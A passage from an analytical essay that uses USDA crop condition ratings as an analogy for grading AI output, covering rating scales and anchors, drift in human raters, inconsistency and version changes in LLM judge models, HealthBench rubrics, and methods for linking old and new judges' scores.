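Bundy and colleagues' figures for corn and soybeans are lower than Irwin and Good's. The two studies summarized the five grades differently and covered different years. Bundy and colleagues also stopped at the end of September, whereas Irwin and Good used the last rating of each season. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

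The ratings predicted best in the final weeks. The satellite indices usually predicted best between mid-July and early August, then got worse as the crops ripened. At their best, the ratings beat every satellite index at its best for eight of the ten crops, all except oats and rice. For rice, the greenness index was the best predictor, but greener fields tended to have lower yields.

For example, in 2023 the corn condition index fell from 3.70 to 3.48 after a very dry June. Rain in July helped only a little, and the index stayed below its long-term average for the rest of the season. But the combined satellite index was above average from late June to mid-August. The harvest came in 1.9% below trend, which matched the reporters' ratings better than the satellite index.

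The study also compared the measures within states, and the ratings were the best predictor in 85 of 105 combinations of state and crop. That comparison uses each measure's best week, which favours the ratings somewhat because their best week usually comes later, when more of the season's weather is known. Satellites did better for every crop in California and Idaho, and for corn, cotton, peanuts and rice in Texas. Bundy and colleagues' 2024 study lists two weaknesses of the ratings that may be relevant here. The data don't separate irrigated fields from rain-fed ones, and a single figure for a state as large as Texas can hide very different conditions.

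The ratings look less predictive on a simpler test, in which Bundy and colleagues checked whether a season's average rating and its harvest were both above normal or both below it. Across all the crops and years, the two matched 70% of the time, compared with 61% to 65% for the satellite indices and about 50% expected by chance.

The cotton and rice ratings never explained enough of the variance to count as statistically significant, even though that takes only about 10% with 38 seasons of data and about 14% with the 28 seasons available for rice. One possible reason is that management strongly influences both crops. Farmers often flood or irrigate rice, for example, which may protect it from the dry spells that visibly damage corn. Difficulty in seeing the crop can't be the whole reason, because peanuts grow underground and their ratings still explained more than half of the variance.

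Reporters and NASS follow the same procedure for cotton as for corn, but the method works for corn and not for cotton. Forecasters could not have predicted this from the procedure and needed decades of harvests to find it out. A forecaster who had tested only the corn ratings would have had good reason to trust the cotton ratings too.

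## What does a grade mean when the thing being graded keeps improving?

A rating of "good" means normal yield prospects, so the condition rating compares a crop with a standard that rises as farming improves. It can show whether this year's crop is better than farmers had reason to expect, but not whether crops are better than they were 20 years ago. Trend yield rose by about 40 bushels per acre between 1991 and 2012, but a crop that matched the trend would have earned about the same rating in either year.

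Crop forecasters can work out the trend and add it back because USDA also estimates yields. An AI evaluator who has only relative ratings can't do that.

USDA rates pasture in the same five grades as crops, and its definition of the lowest grade comes close to a fixed anchor for the scale. Pasture is "very poor" if it provides little or no feed for the time of year and farmers have to give their livestock extra feed to keep them in condition. Livestock need that extra feed no matter what farmers have come to see as normal.

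### How far apart are the grades?

Beguería and Maneta (2020), in *Qualitative crop condition survey reveals spatiotemporal production patterns*, examined how reporters use the five grades. They fitted an ordinal probit model to weekly state ratings of corn, soybeans, cotton and winter wheat from 1987 onwards. The model uses only the order of the grades and does not assume that they are equally far apart.

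The model represents crop condition as a position on a continuous line, which four thresholds divide into five grades. Positions are scattered in a bell curve around a centre, S, with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a rating falls in a given grade or a lower one is

P(grade j or lower) = Φ(θj − S)

Here θj is the upper threshold of grade j, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A better crop has a higher S, which moves the curve up the line and leaves less of it below each threshold. S is the sum of six terms. For the last four, the table gives the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average.

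| Term in S | What it captures | Estimate for corn |
|---|---|---|
| βy × year | Long-run change common to all states | −0.040 |
| βw × week | Change during the season common to all states | −0.030 |
| State level | Whether a state usually rates high or low | Standard deviation 0.614 |
| State trend × year | A state's own long-run change | Standard deviation 0.550 |
| State pattern × week | A state's own change during the season | Standard deviation 0.044 |
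| ε | How good the crop is in that state and week, after removing everything above | Standard deviation 0.477 |

The article has plus signs in front of these terms, but Beguería and Maneta interpret negative coefficients as lower ratings, which requires the minus sign used here. They later use the last term, ε, to forecast yields.

An average crop has an S of zero, so the thresholds alone determine how much of it falls in each grade. For corn, Φ(−0.523) is 30.0% and Φ(1.038) is 85.0%, so the difference, 55.0% of the crop, is rated "good".

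| Grade | Position on the line | Share of an average corn crop |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor | Below −2.224 | 1.3% |
| Poor | −2.224 to −1.504 | 5.3% |
| Fair | −1.504 to −0.523 | 23.4% |
| Good | −0.523 to 1.038 | 55.0% |
| Excellent | Above 1.038 | 15.0% |

"Good" covers more than twice as much of the model's line as "poor" (1.56 against 0.72), so a crop can improve a lot and still be rated "good". The usual condition index counts every step between grades as one. In the model, the average "excellent" acre is 1.35 above the average "good" acre, but the average "poor" acre is only 0.79 above the average "very poor" one. These distances measure perceived condition, not bushels, and depend on the assumption of a bell curve.

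That assumption fits the national corn rating of 1 August 2016 well. Raising S from 0 to 0.18 gives shares of 1, 4, 19, 56 and 20%, from very poor to excellent. The actual rating was 1, 5, 18, 56 and 20%, so adjusting S alone reproduces it almost exactly. The assumption fits Colorado's rating in September 2026 poorly. If S is set to match the 35% of the state's corn that was good or excellent, the model predicts 18% poor and 37% fair, but reporters put 36% in poor and 13% in fair. A mix of thriving irrigated fields and parched ones could produce such a rating, which has two peaks where a bell curve has only one.

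The thresholds are similarly spaced for all four crops, with "good" between 1.56 and 1.71 wide for each, and Beguería and Maneta describe them as almost identical. But the thresholds for corn are lower on the line, so an average corn crop is rated 70% good or excellent, compared with 60% or 61% for the other three. A rating of 65% is therefore below average for corn and above average for soybeans.

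### Do reporters share one standard?

Yields of all four crops rose persistently over the period, so the ratings would have risen year after year if reporters had kept their 1987 idea of a normal yield. The long-run term, βy, shows little or no such rise. It is −0.040 for corn and 0.007 for winter wheat, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Soybeans and cotton have small but significant upward trends, of 0.078 and 0.066. Reporters must therefore have raised their expectations nearly as fast as yields rose.

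Reporters did not adjust their idea of normal equally well everywhere. Corn and soybean ratings tended to rise in states where yields grew faster than elsewhere, and to fall in states where yields grew more slowly. This would not happen if reporters' idea of normal kept up with yields in their own state. Their expectations seem either to lag behind local progress or to follow progress across a wider area.

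Average corn yields ranged from 113 to 155 bushels per acre among the states with complete records, and the higher-yielding states also had higher ratings. Beguería and Maneta infer from this that reporters everywhere share one standard. They argue that the ratings would still represent local conditions even if reporters switched states at random.

The pattern fits a shared standard, because a reporter with a national idea of normal would rate the 155-bushel state higher. It fits a purely local standard less well, because both states should then get the same rating in an ordinary year. If the standard is shared, part of the gap between Iowa's 77% and Colorado's 35% in September 2026 exists because Iowa is better for growing corn, not only because it had a better season.

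Still, a correlation between yields and ratings is indirect evidence. Low-yielding states may suffer more droughts, in which case reporters with a local standard would also give them lower ratings on average. Or reporters in the big corn states may simply be generous. Soybeans help to test the second explanation, since generous reporters would presumably rate both crops too highly. The standard deviation of the state levels is only 0.141 for soybeans, compared with 0.614 for corn. In a state one standard deviation above the mean, an average corn crop would be 87% good or excellent, and in a state one below it, 46%. For soybeans the figures are 66% and 55%. General generosity therefore can't explain most of the corn gap. (The corn figures apply to the model's reference year, and the gap changes over time because states with higher levels tended to have lower trends.)

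The direct test would be to have reporters from different states rate the same fields. AI evaluators can easily run a similar test, because any number of judge models can grade the same answer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) did this with essays and found two judge models that correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Swapping one judge for the other would barely affect how well the ranking matched the human ranking, but it could turn a pass into a fail.

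### Scores from 1 to 10

A judge model asked for a score from 1 to 10 has to use its own standard. In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) had 12 models write analogies and grade one another's work, and observes that an 8 from one model is equivalent to a 6 from another. The strongest entries also receive similar scores near the top of the scale. Nordfors therefore showed every judge the same reference entry and fixed its score at 7. The gap between the top eight models and the bottom four more than doubled relative to the spread of the scores. Wider gaps make a ranking easier to read, but they don't prove that it is more accurate.

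Other experiments did check accuracy. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) gave six judge models answers known to be correct. The judges awarded 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge, but 97.5% of the time when they could see the correct answer.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added a reference answer worth full marks to the judges' instructions. This changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the benchmark, and generally brought them closer to human scores than any other version of the instructions did. Reference answers worth 1 to 4 points helped less, because several judges then tended to give everything a similar score. A reference answer can therefore pull scores towards its own as well as make them steadier.

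The length of the scale matters less. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six judge models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the two groups' average scores with a statistic that equals 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one group consistently scores higher.

| Scale | Agreement between people and judge models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
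|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The popular 0–10 scale had the lowest agreement overall, but the differences between scales are small and their order depends on the task. For open-ended questions from a test called MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale had the highest agreement, although that result is based on just 25 items. Agreement varied much more by type of task than by scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and only 0.517 for the open-ended questions.

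Small changes in how a rubric is written can also change scores. When Li, Dou and colleagues listed the grade descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed 24% of its scores on one benchmark and the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed 46%. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judge models tend to choose grades at particular positions in the list, and that the order of the criteria affects the scores when a judge applies several at once.

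Some of those changes could be noise, because judge models don't always repeat their own scores. To measure that noise, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran each judge twice on the original version. They also tested a version that kept the wording of each grade but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very bad, then converted the scores back. On a test of article summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when nothing had changed and 80.8% when the numbers were reversed. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Reversing the numbers therefore lowered Gemma's agreement about four times as much as GPT-5.4's, a difference that the reversed runs alone would not show.

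Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two percentage points in 30. It affected six of the seven judges least when they checked whether a summary's claims matched the source article, and more when they judged its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges rely more on the numbers when they have nothing outside the answer to check against, but safety criteria don't fit this hypothesis.

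USDA's reporters avoid this problem because they sort acres into named grades, and analysts attach numbers afterwards. It isn't clear that using letters would solve it for judge models, though. In experiments by Li, Dou and colleagues, replacing 1–5 with E–A changed roughly a fifth to a third of scores in most cases and improved agreement with human scores for some judges but not others.

### HealthBench and the written rubric

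A written rubric replaces one overall impression with many narrower questions. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, does this for medical advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 realistic scenarios, which come with about 48,000 criteria. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

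Suppose an answer about chest pain can earn 10 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 8 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that gives only the ambulance advice and the drug recommendation scores (10 − 8) / 15, or about 13%.

GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, does the marking. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that two physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician at the same rates. These percentages are hard to interpret because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader who always answered "met" would agree with them that often. HealthBench therefore also uses macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on the "met" and "not met" verdicts with equal weight. Always answering "met" would score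 only about 0.44, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

Physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness explain very little of this, since the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. The physicians were therefore nearly equal in strictness, and Beguería and Maneta infer the same about crop reporters from much weaker evidence.

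They disagreed about particular cases. They split 28% of the time when the question was ambiguous or left out relevant information, and about 13% of the time when it was clear. The rate was also about 13% for questions with real medical uncertainty but no missing information. Better-written questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but only somewhat, because the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in it.

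Judge models are much less interchangeable, even when given the rubric, so a HealthBench score means little unless the judge is named. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with those OpenAI had published. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, the score was 6.9 points higher on the full HealthBench and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, it was 16.3 and 27.4 points higher.

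Rubrics can also reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that outscored GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard until its developers adjusted for length. It then scored 25.25, behind GPT-5.6-sol at 41.21 and Claude Opus 5 at 31.97. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol.

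### A professional's work as the anchor

A HealthBench score of 60% doesn't mean that a model is 60% as good as a doctor. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 both outscored answers that physicians had written themselves, so the physicians scored well below 100%. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval compare AI work directly with a professional's, which gives the scale a reference point that a client can understand.

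Whether that anchor is fixed depends on how the testers define it. The Remote Labor Index uses work that freelancers have already delivered, so its anchor is fixed. Epoch AI's graders apply an employer's current standard for its staff, which can rise. If employees produce better work with the help of AI, their employer may come to expect it. A model that improves at the same pace would then keep getting the same grade, much as corn does.

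A fixed anchor has the opposite weakness, because systems can outgrow the scale. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full HealthBench test and the later model o3 scored 59.8%. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated, they scored 88.7% and 92.8%. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is therefore 28 points on one scale and four on the other. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) finds that even the full test no longer separates the leading models well and that HealthBench Hard has largely replaced it.

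Scores can also stall well below 100%. On the mental-health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the best model scored about 0.63, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, below the 0.620 of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. The newer model may be worse at these conversations. But shorter answers could also lower a score, and no answer can satisfy every grader if the graders disagree about what meets a criterion.

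An invented example shows what each kind of scale misses. Each year, a company tests its best model on the same questions and asks reviewers whether the model is better or worse than they expected for that year. The model's ability rises by one unit a year until year 5, then by only 0.2 units in year 6. Each unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

| Year | Ability | Right answers on the fixed test | Grade relative to expectations |
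|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | Normal |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% | Normal |
| 5 | 4 | 98.2% | Normal |
| 6 | 4.2 | 98.5% | Below normal |

The relative grade stays the same from year 1 to year 5, although the model goes from getting half the questions wrong to getting one in 56 wrong. In year 6 the model improves less than usual, but this barely shows on the fixed test, where the score rises by 0.3 points and would have risen by only 1.1 in a normal year. Someone deciding whether the model is reliable enough for a job needs the fixed test, but checking whether progress has slowed requires the relative grade or a harder test.

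The anchor's position on the scale also matters. USDA's scale has three grades below normal and only one above it, which suits a crop that can fail completely but seldom beats normal by much. AI systems have mostly improved, so a scale for them needs more room above the anchor. Nordfors left three points above the reference entry. If the reference answer is worth full marks, a judge can't score a better answer any higher.

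## Do raters' standards change over time, and how can one tell?

From 1986 to 1998, the share of corn rated good or excellent fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points between the first rating of the season and the last. From 1999 to 2016, it fell by an average of 7.6 points. For soybeans, the average decline grew from 1.8 points to 10.5. farmdoc daily reported the change in 2017, and Irwin and Hubbs (2018) still found it after adding another soybean season in *What to Make of High Early Season Crop Condition Ratings for Soybeans?* Some decline during the season is normal, but that doesn't explain why the decline grew.

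The researchers chose the dividing year after noticing the break in charts, which tends to exaggerate a difference. A few extreme seasons also have a large effect on the averages. Without the droughts of 1988 and 2012 and the unusual recovery of 1990, the corn share rose by about half a point in an average season before 1999 and fell by 5 points afterwards, so most of the shift remains. The soybean shift depends more on extreme seasons. Without the 28-point rise of 1992 and the three largest falls, all in 1999 or later, the average decline grew only from 4.3 points to 7.1.

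For soybeans, the better evidence is that the first rating of the season has risen gradually, while the final rating has not. For corn, neither the first rating nor the final one has a clear trend.

### Four possible causes

Whatever changed the gap between the first and last ratings must have affected June ratings more than September ratings. If reporters had simply become ten points more generous, both ratings would have risen by ten points and the gap would have stayed the same. Since 1999, the corn rating has been about eight points above its final level from early June to early July, and has fallen to that level by mid-August.

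The table shows how each of farmdoc daily's candidate causes could widen the gap, and what data could test it.

| Possible cause | How it could widen the gap | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Kinder springs raise the first rating, or harsher summers lower the last | Records of rain, temperature and soil moisture |
| Earlier planting | The plants are further along when reporters first rate them | Planting dates, compared between states where planting moved earlier and states where it did not |
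| Changed methods | A new form or procedure alters the answers | A dated list of changes, to see whether ratings jumped at the same time everywhere |
| New reporters | Newcomers are more optimistic about young crops | Each reporter's job and years of service |

A first rating of 75%, in a state that used to start at 65%, could mean better plants or more generous reporters, and the ratings alone can't show which. The harvest can help check the final ratings. If reporters now gave higher ratings than they used to for crops with yields equally far above or below trend, their standard would have slipped. The harvest is much less help with the first ratings, because a summer of weather comes between them and the harvest. Checking those ratings would take an independent measure of the fields in June, such as satellite images of plants at the same stage of growth each year.

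Only the fourth cause concerns the raters themselves. The vast majority of reporters apparently used to be county extension agents, according to farmdoc daily. As the number of agents declined, Farm Service Agency staff and managers of grain elevators, which buy and store farmers' crops, replaced them. NASS doesn't publish the make-up of its panel, so outsiders can't tell how quickly this happened.

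Turnover can change a panel's standard even if no individual's standard changes. Suppose that newcomers had replaced half of the soybean reporters by 1999. To widen the gap by the full 8.7 points, they would have had to rate the June crop about 17 points higher than the people they replaced would have, but rate the September crop the same. That is a large difference between people working from the same definitions. Without the extreme seasons, the gap widened by 2.8 points, and the newcomers' June ratings would need to be only about 6 points higher to explain that, which is easier to believe.

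NASS could measure how future changes of reporter affect a county's ratings by having the outgoing and incoming reporters both rate the county for one season. It could also compare ratings from counties that kept their extension agent with those from neighbouring counties that lost theirs.

### An 11-point jump in Illinois

On 9 August 2021, USDA rated 79% of Illinois corn in the top two grades, up from 68% a week earlier. According to Brownfield Ag News' *Illinois corn and soybean condition ratings bounce back*, soybeans also rose 11 points, from 67% to 78%, and pasture rose from 59% to 73%. The weather does not obviously explain these increases. WRUL's *Corn and Beans Looking Good* (2021) reported that the state received only 0.10 inches of rain that week, 0.85 inches less than normal. Corn ratings fell two points in neighbouring Indiana and one point in Iowa, according to RFD-TV's *USDA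 Crop Progress Report* (2021).

Arlan Suderman, an economist at the commodities firm StoneX, asked NASS whether the figure was a mistake. AgWeb's *USDA's Weekly Crop Report Creates Controversy with Sudden Spike in Illinois Ratings* (2021) reports that the head of NASS's crops branch confirmed the numbers were correct and said that the weekly numbers matter less than the direction of the ratings and comparisons over time. Suderman still found the timing suspicious, because USDA was about to publish its crop production forecast.

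That forecast put the Illinois corn yield at a record 214 bushels per acre, according to Soybean & Corn Advisor (2021), so a high rating was not absurd in itself. But the good-to-excellent share fell to 74% a week later, according to the Central Illinois Farm Network (2021), and the week after that Illinois had the largest decline in corn condition, according to DTN's *Corn, Soybean Conditions Continue to Fall in Latest USDA Crop Progress Report* (2021). By the end of August the share was back to about 70%, judging by a comparison in Voice of Muscatine's *Illinois corn, soybean ratings fall slightly* (2022).

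I doubt that corn, soybeans and pasture all improved that much in a dry week, especially since corn's rating lost most of its gain within three weeks. A change in who answered seems more likely to me than a change in the plants, since only about half of the panel replies in an average week, but NASS didn't give that explanation. NASS advises watching the direction of the ratings, which doesn't help much here because the direction itself looked wrong.

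A real change in the weather usually affects neighbouring states. During the drought of June 2023, corn ratings fell by 12 points in Illinois and 11 in Iowa in the same week, and by more than 10 in the Dakotas, according to RFD-TV's *USDA Crop Progress Report* (2023).

### Graders who change their criteria

People who grade AI output can change their standards within a single session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool that helps write automatic checks for AI output. The participants checked lists of the people, companies and other entities that a model had found in 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the lists, but they had to see some lists before they knew their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift.

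Participants' standards changed in two ways. Some participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns. A list that failed early in the grading could therefore have passed later.

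Some participants went back and changed their earlier grades, which works well when there are few to review. One participant instead twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier ones. Those grades would look reliable in a consistency test, even though the participant no longer agreed with them.

The study is small and mostly describes what people did, so it can't show how much such changes affect a score. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured changes in scores directly. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas out of 10 in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know it would be repeated.

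Between the rounds, Zhang and her co-authors used the first set of ratings to improve how their system chose its ideas. The AI ideas then scored 0.29 points higher, but the idea that was repeated unchanged also rose, by 0.44 points. Subtracting each researcher's own change on the repeated idea turns the 0.29-point gain into a 0.16-point decline.

That result is uncertain. The rise of 0.44 could be chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both no improvement and the original 0.29. With only one repeated idea per person, the correction added a lot of noise. Still, the study shows that a team without the repeated idea would have had no reason to doubt its progress.

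The relative weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly. This matters because a general change in generosity is much easier to correct than a change in what graders value. Graders may also value the wrong things from the start. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded AI answers over three rounds tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

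### When the pool of graders changes

Two careful graders can also read the same criterion differently. Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues all wanted to keep hashtags out of the lists. One took this to mean that a tweet containing "#Nike" should produce no entry for Nike, while another wanted the entry without the hash sign. If the second participant replaced the first halfway through a project, the scores would rise even though the AI system hadn't changed.

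Exam boards have long dealt with this problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out a standard method, the many-facet Rasch model, which separates a grader's severity from the quality of the work:

log(chance of grade k / chance of grade k − 1) = ability − task difficulty − grader severity − threshold of grade k

A grader who is one unit more severe lowers the odds of the higher of two neighbouring grades by a factor of about 2.7, regardless of the work being graded. The model can estimate severity only if different graders grade some of the same work. Otherwise, higher grades could come from either a more lenient grader or better answers.

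Crop reporters rarely rate the same crops as one another, because each rates only the county they know. AI evaluators can have several graders rate some of the same answers.

### How stable is a judge model?

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers even if nobody has changed the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes differences more likely, and a few close calls account for most of the differences. For the median question, only 4% to 6% of the verdicts differed.

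Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in all three runs for 94% of items at temperature 0. Consistency also depends on the task. On the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, the most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

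This variation is noise, not drift, but anyone looking for drift has to know how large it is.

A new prompt can change the standard. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Changing the scoring procedure can have a much larger effect. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), it moved the average scores of four AI raters by 22 to 46 points out of 100.

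Judges can also fail to change their verdicts when the criteria change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, the medical test, but kept the conversations and answers the same. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict. The judge tested reversed its verdicts for only 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of answers from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the failures. A company that tightens its rubric can't assume its judge will grade more strictly.

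### What happens when a new version replaces the judge

*LLM Judges as Raters* compared successive versions of several judge models on the same 977 Brazilian student essays, scored out of 1,000. Since the essays didn't change, any change in the average score came from the judge.

| Old version | New version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
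| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes are too large to be chance, and they go in both directions. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher. Old and new versions of models scored the same proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a model's release date which way to adjust its scores.

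A newer judge is also not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series on three sets of pairwise comparisons. None of the nine steps from one release to the next changed accuracy significantly. The latest version, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one of the sets when the two answers swapped places.

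An average score can hide a judge's worst failures. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but its average just made it look more lenient than version 3.1. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, but its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad ones. The same version still separated good code from bad, so a check on one kind of task doesn't guarantee that a judge will work on another.

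### How to link old and new grades

The remedy is to have the old and new graders grade the same work. Suppose a company's old judge gave last year's AI system an average of 62 out of 100, and its new judge gives this year's system 70, an apparent gain of eight points.

1. The company keeps 100 of last year's answers, ranging from poor to excellent, exactly as the old judge first saw them.
2. Both judges grade all 100, with nothing to indicate how old the answers are. The old judge's average is 60 and the new judge's is 65.
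3. The offset is the average difference, 65 − 60 = 5 points. If the differences on single answers have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the offset is 10 / √100 = 1, so the true offset probably lies between 3 and 7.
4. The company subtracts the offset from the new scores. This year's system gets 70 − 5 = 65, and the gain shrinks from eight points to three, give or take two.

With only 25 old answers, the standard error would be 2, and the gain could be anywhere from −1 to 7. The number of answers to keep therefore depends on the smallest change that matters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100. With 100 essays, the average correction almost exactly cancelled the false 133-point fall, and a single school's corrected result would usually have been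 within 13 points of the right answer.

Linking makes two years comparable by adjusting scores to the old judge's scale, but it can't show that either judge was right.

The same idea can catch changes that nobody has announced. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a company that monitors its AI product with a judge model and sees the scores fall. Either the product has got worse or the provider has changed the judge. Li mixes a fixed set of old, human-graded answers into the stream of new ones. The product can't affect the old answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. When one version of Gemini secretly replaced another in a test, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter prompt was harder to identify because it also set off the alarm for the product, but the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120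 runs.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A common method tests for a change after every new score and raises the alarm if the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. It gave false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each regraded answer that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks.

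### When linking fails

Old answers can become too easy to show the full difference between two judges. Suppose the new judge is eight points more generous than the old one on difficult work, but 75 of the 100 old answers are so simple that both judges give them full marks. The judges differ only on the other 25, so the average difference is 0.25 × 8 = 2 points. If this year's answers are all difficult, subtracting two points leaves six points of false improvement. The company should therefore add harder answers to the set while it still has access to the old judge.

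Zhang and Yang found a milder case of the same problem. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 proposals in their fixed set, but 0.73 stricter on a larger pool. The two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 33% of cases. A correction based on the fixed set reduced this to 19%.

A single offset also fails if the judges differ in opposite directions on good and bad work. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. An evaluator whose fixed set contained only weak proposals would add 0.80 to every new score, so strong proposals, already 0.43 too high, would end up 1.23 too high. Plotting the difference between the judges' scores against the quality of the work would reveal this, as long as the fixed set includes both weak and strong proposals.

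If the new judge ranks the work differently, no adjustment to its scores can restore the old order. When Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals, replacing the judge changed 37% to 59% of the selection. Part of that was noise, since rerunning the same version of the judge also changed the selection, but replacement added 12 to 35 percentage points. If the order has changed, Zhang and Yang suggest regrading the old items with the new judge or keeping the old one. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, they advise against using it. They set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing much of their data, so the rules need testing on other judges.

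The new judge may also have seen the old items during training. Keeping the fixed set private reduces this risk. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5, and the gap between the two versions' scores was larger on the proposals a judge recognised. Those proposals were also older and better than the rest, so recognition may not be the cause of the larger gap.

Sometimes the old judge is no longer available. During the work for *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 before it had graded the English essays, so nobody could compare it with its successors on those essays. Evaluators can still use an old judge's saved scores, but only for items it graded before it was withdrawn. Human graders leave too, and those who stay may have changed their minds, so evaluators should compare their new grades for old work with their original ones.

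Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate if the work it grades changes. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge may come to agree less with people because users start asking for different things. Having the judge regrade old answers would not reveal this, because neither the answers nor the judge has changed. People would have to grade some of the new work to detect it.

Errors also build up when evaluators link each year's judge to the previous year's. If each link has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, five links together have a standard error of √5, or about 2.2 points. Linking each new judge directly to the first one avoids this buildup, but only while the first judge can still be run and the old answers it graded are still hard enough to tell the judges apart.

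## Which rating errors does averaging remove?

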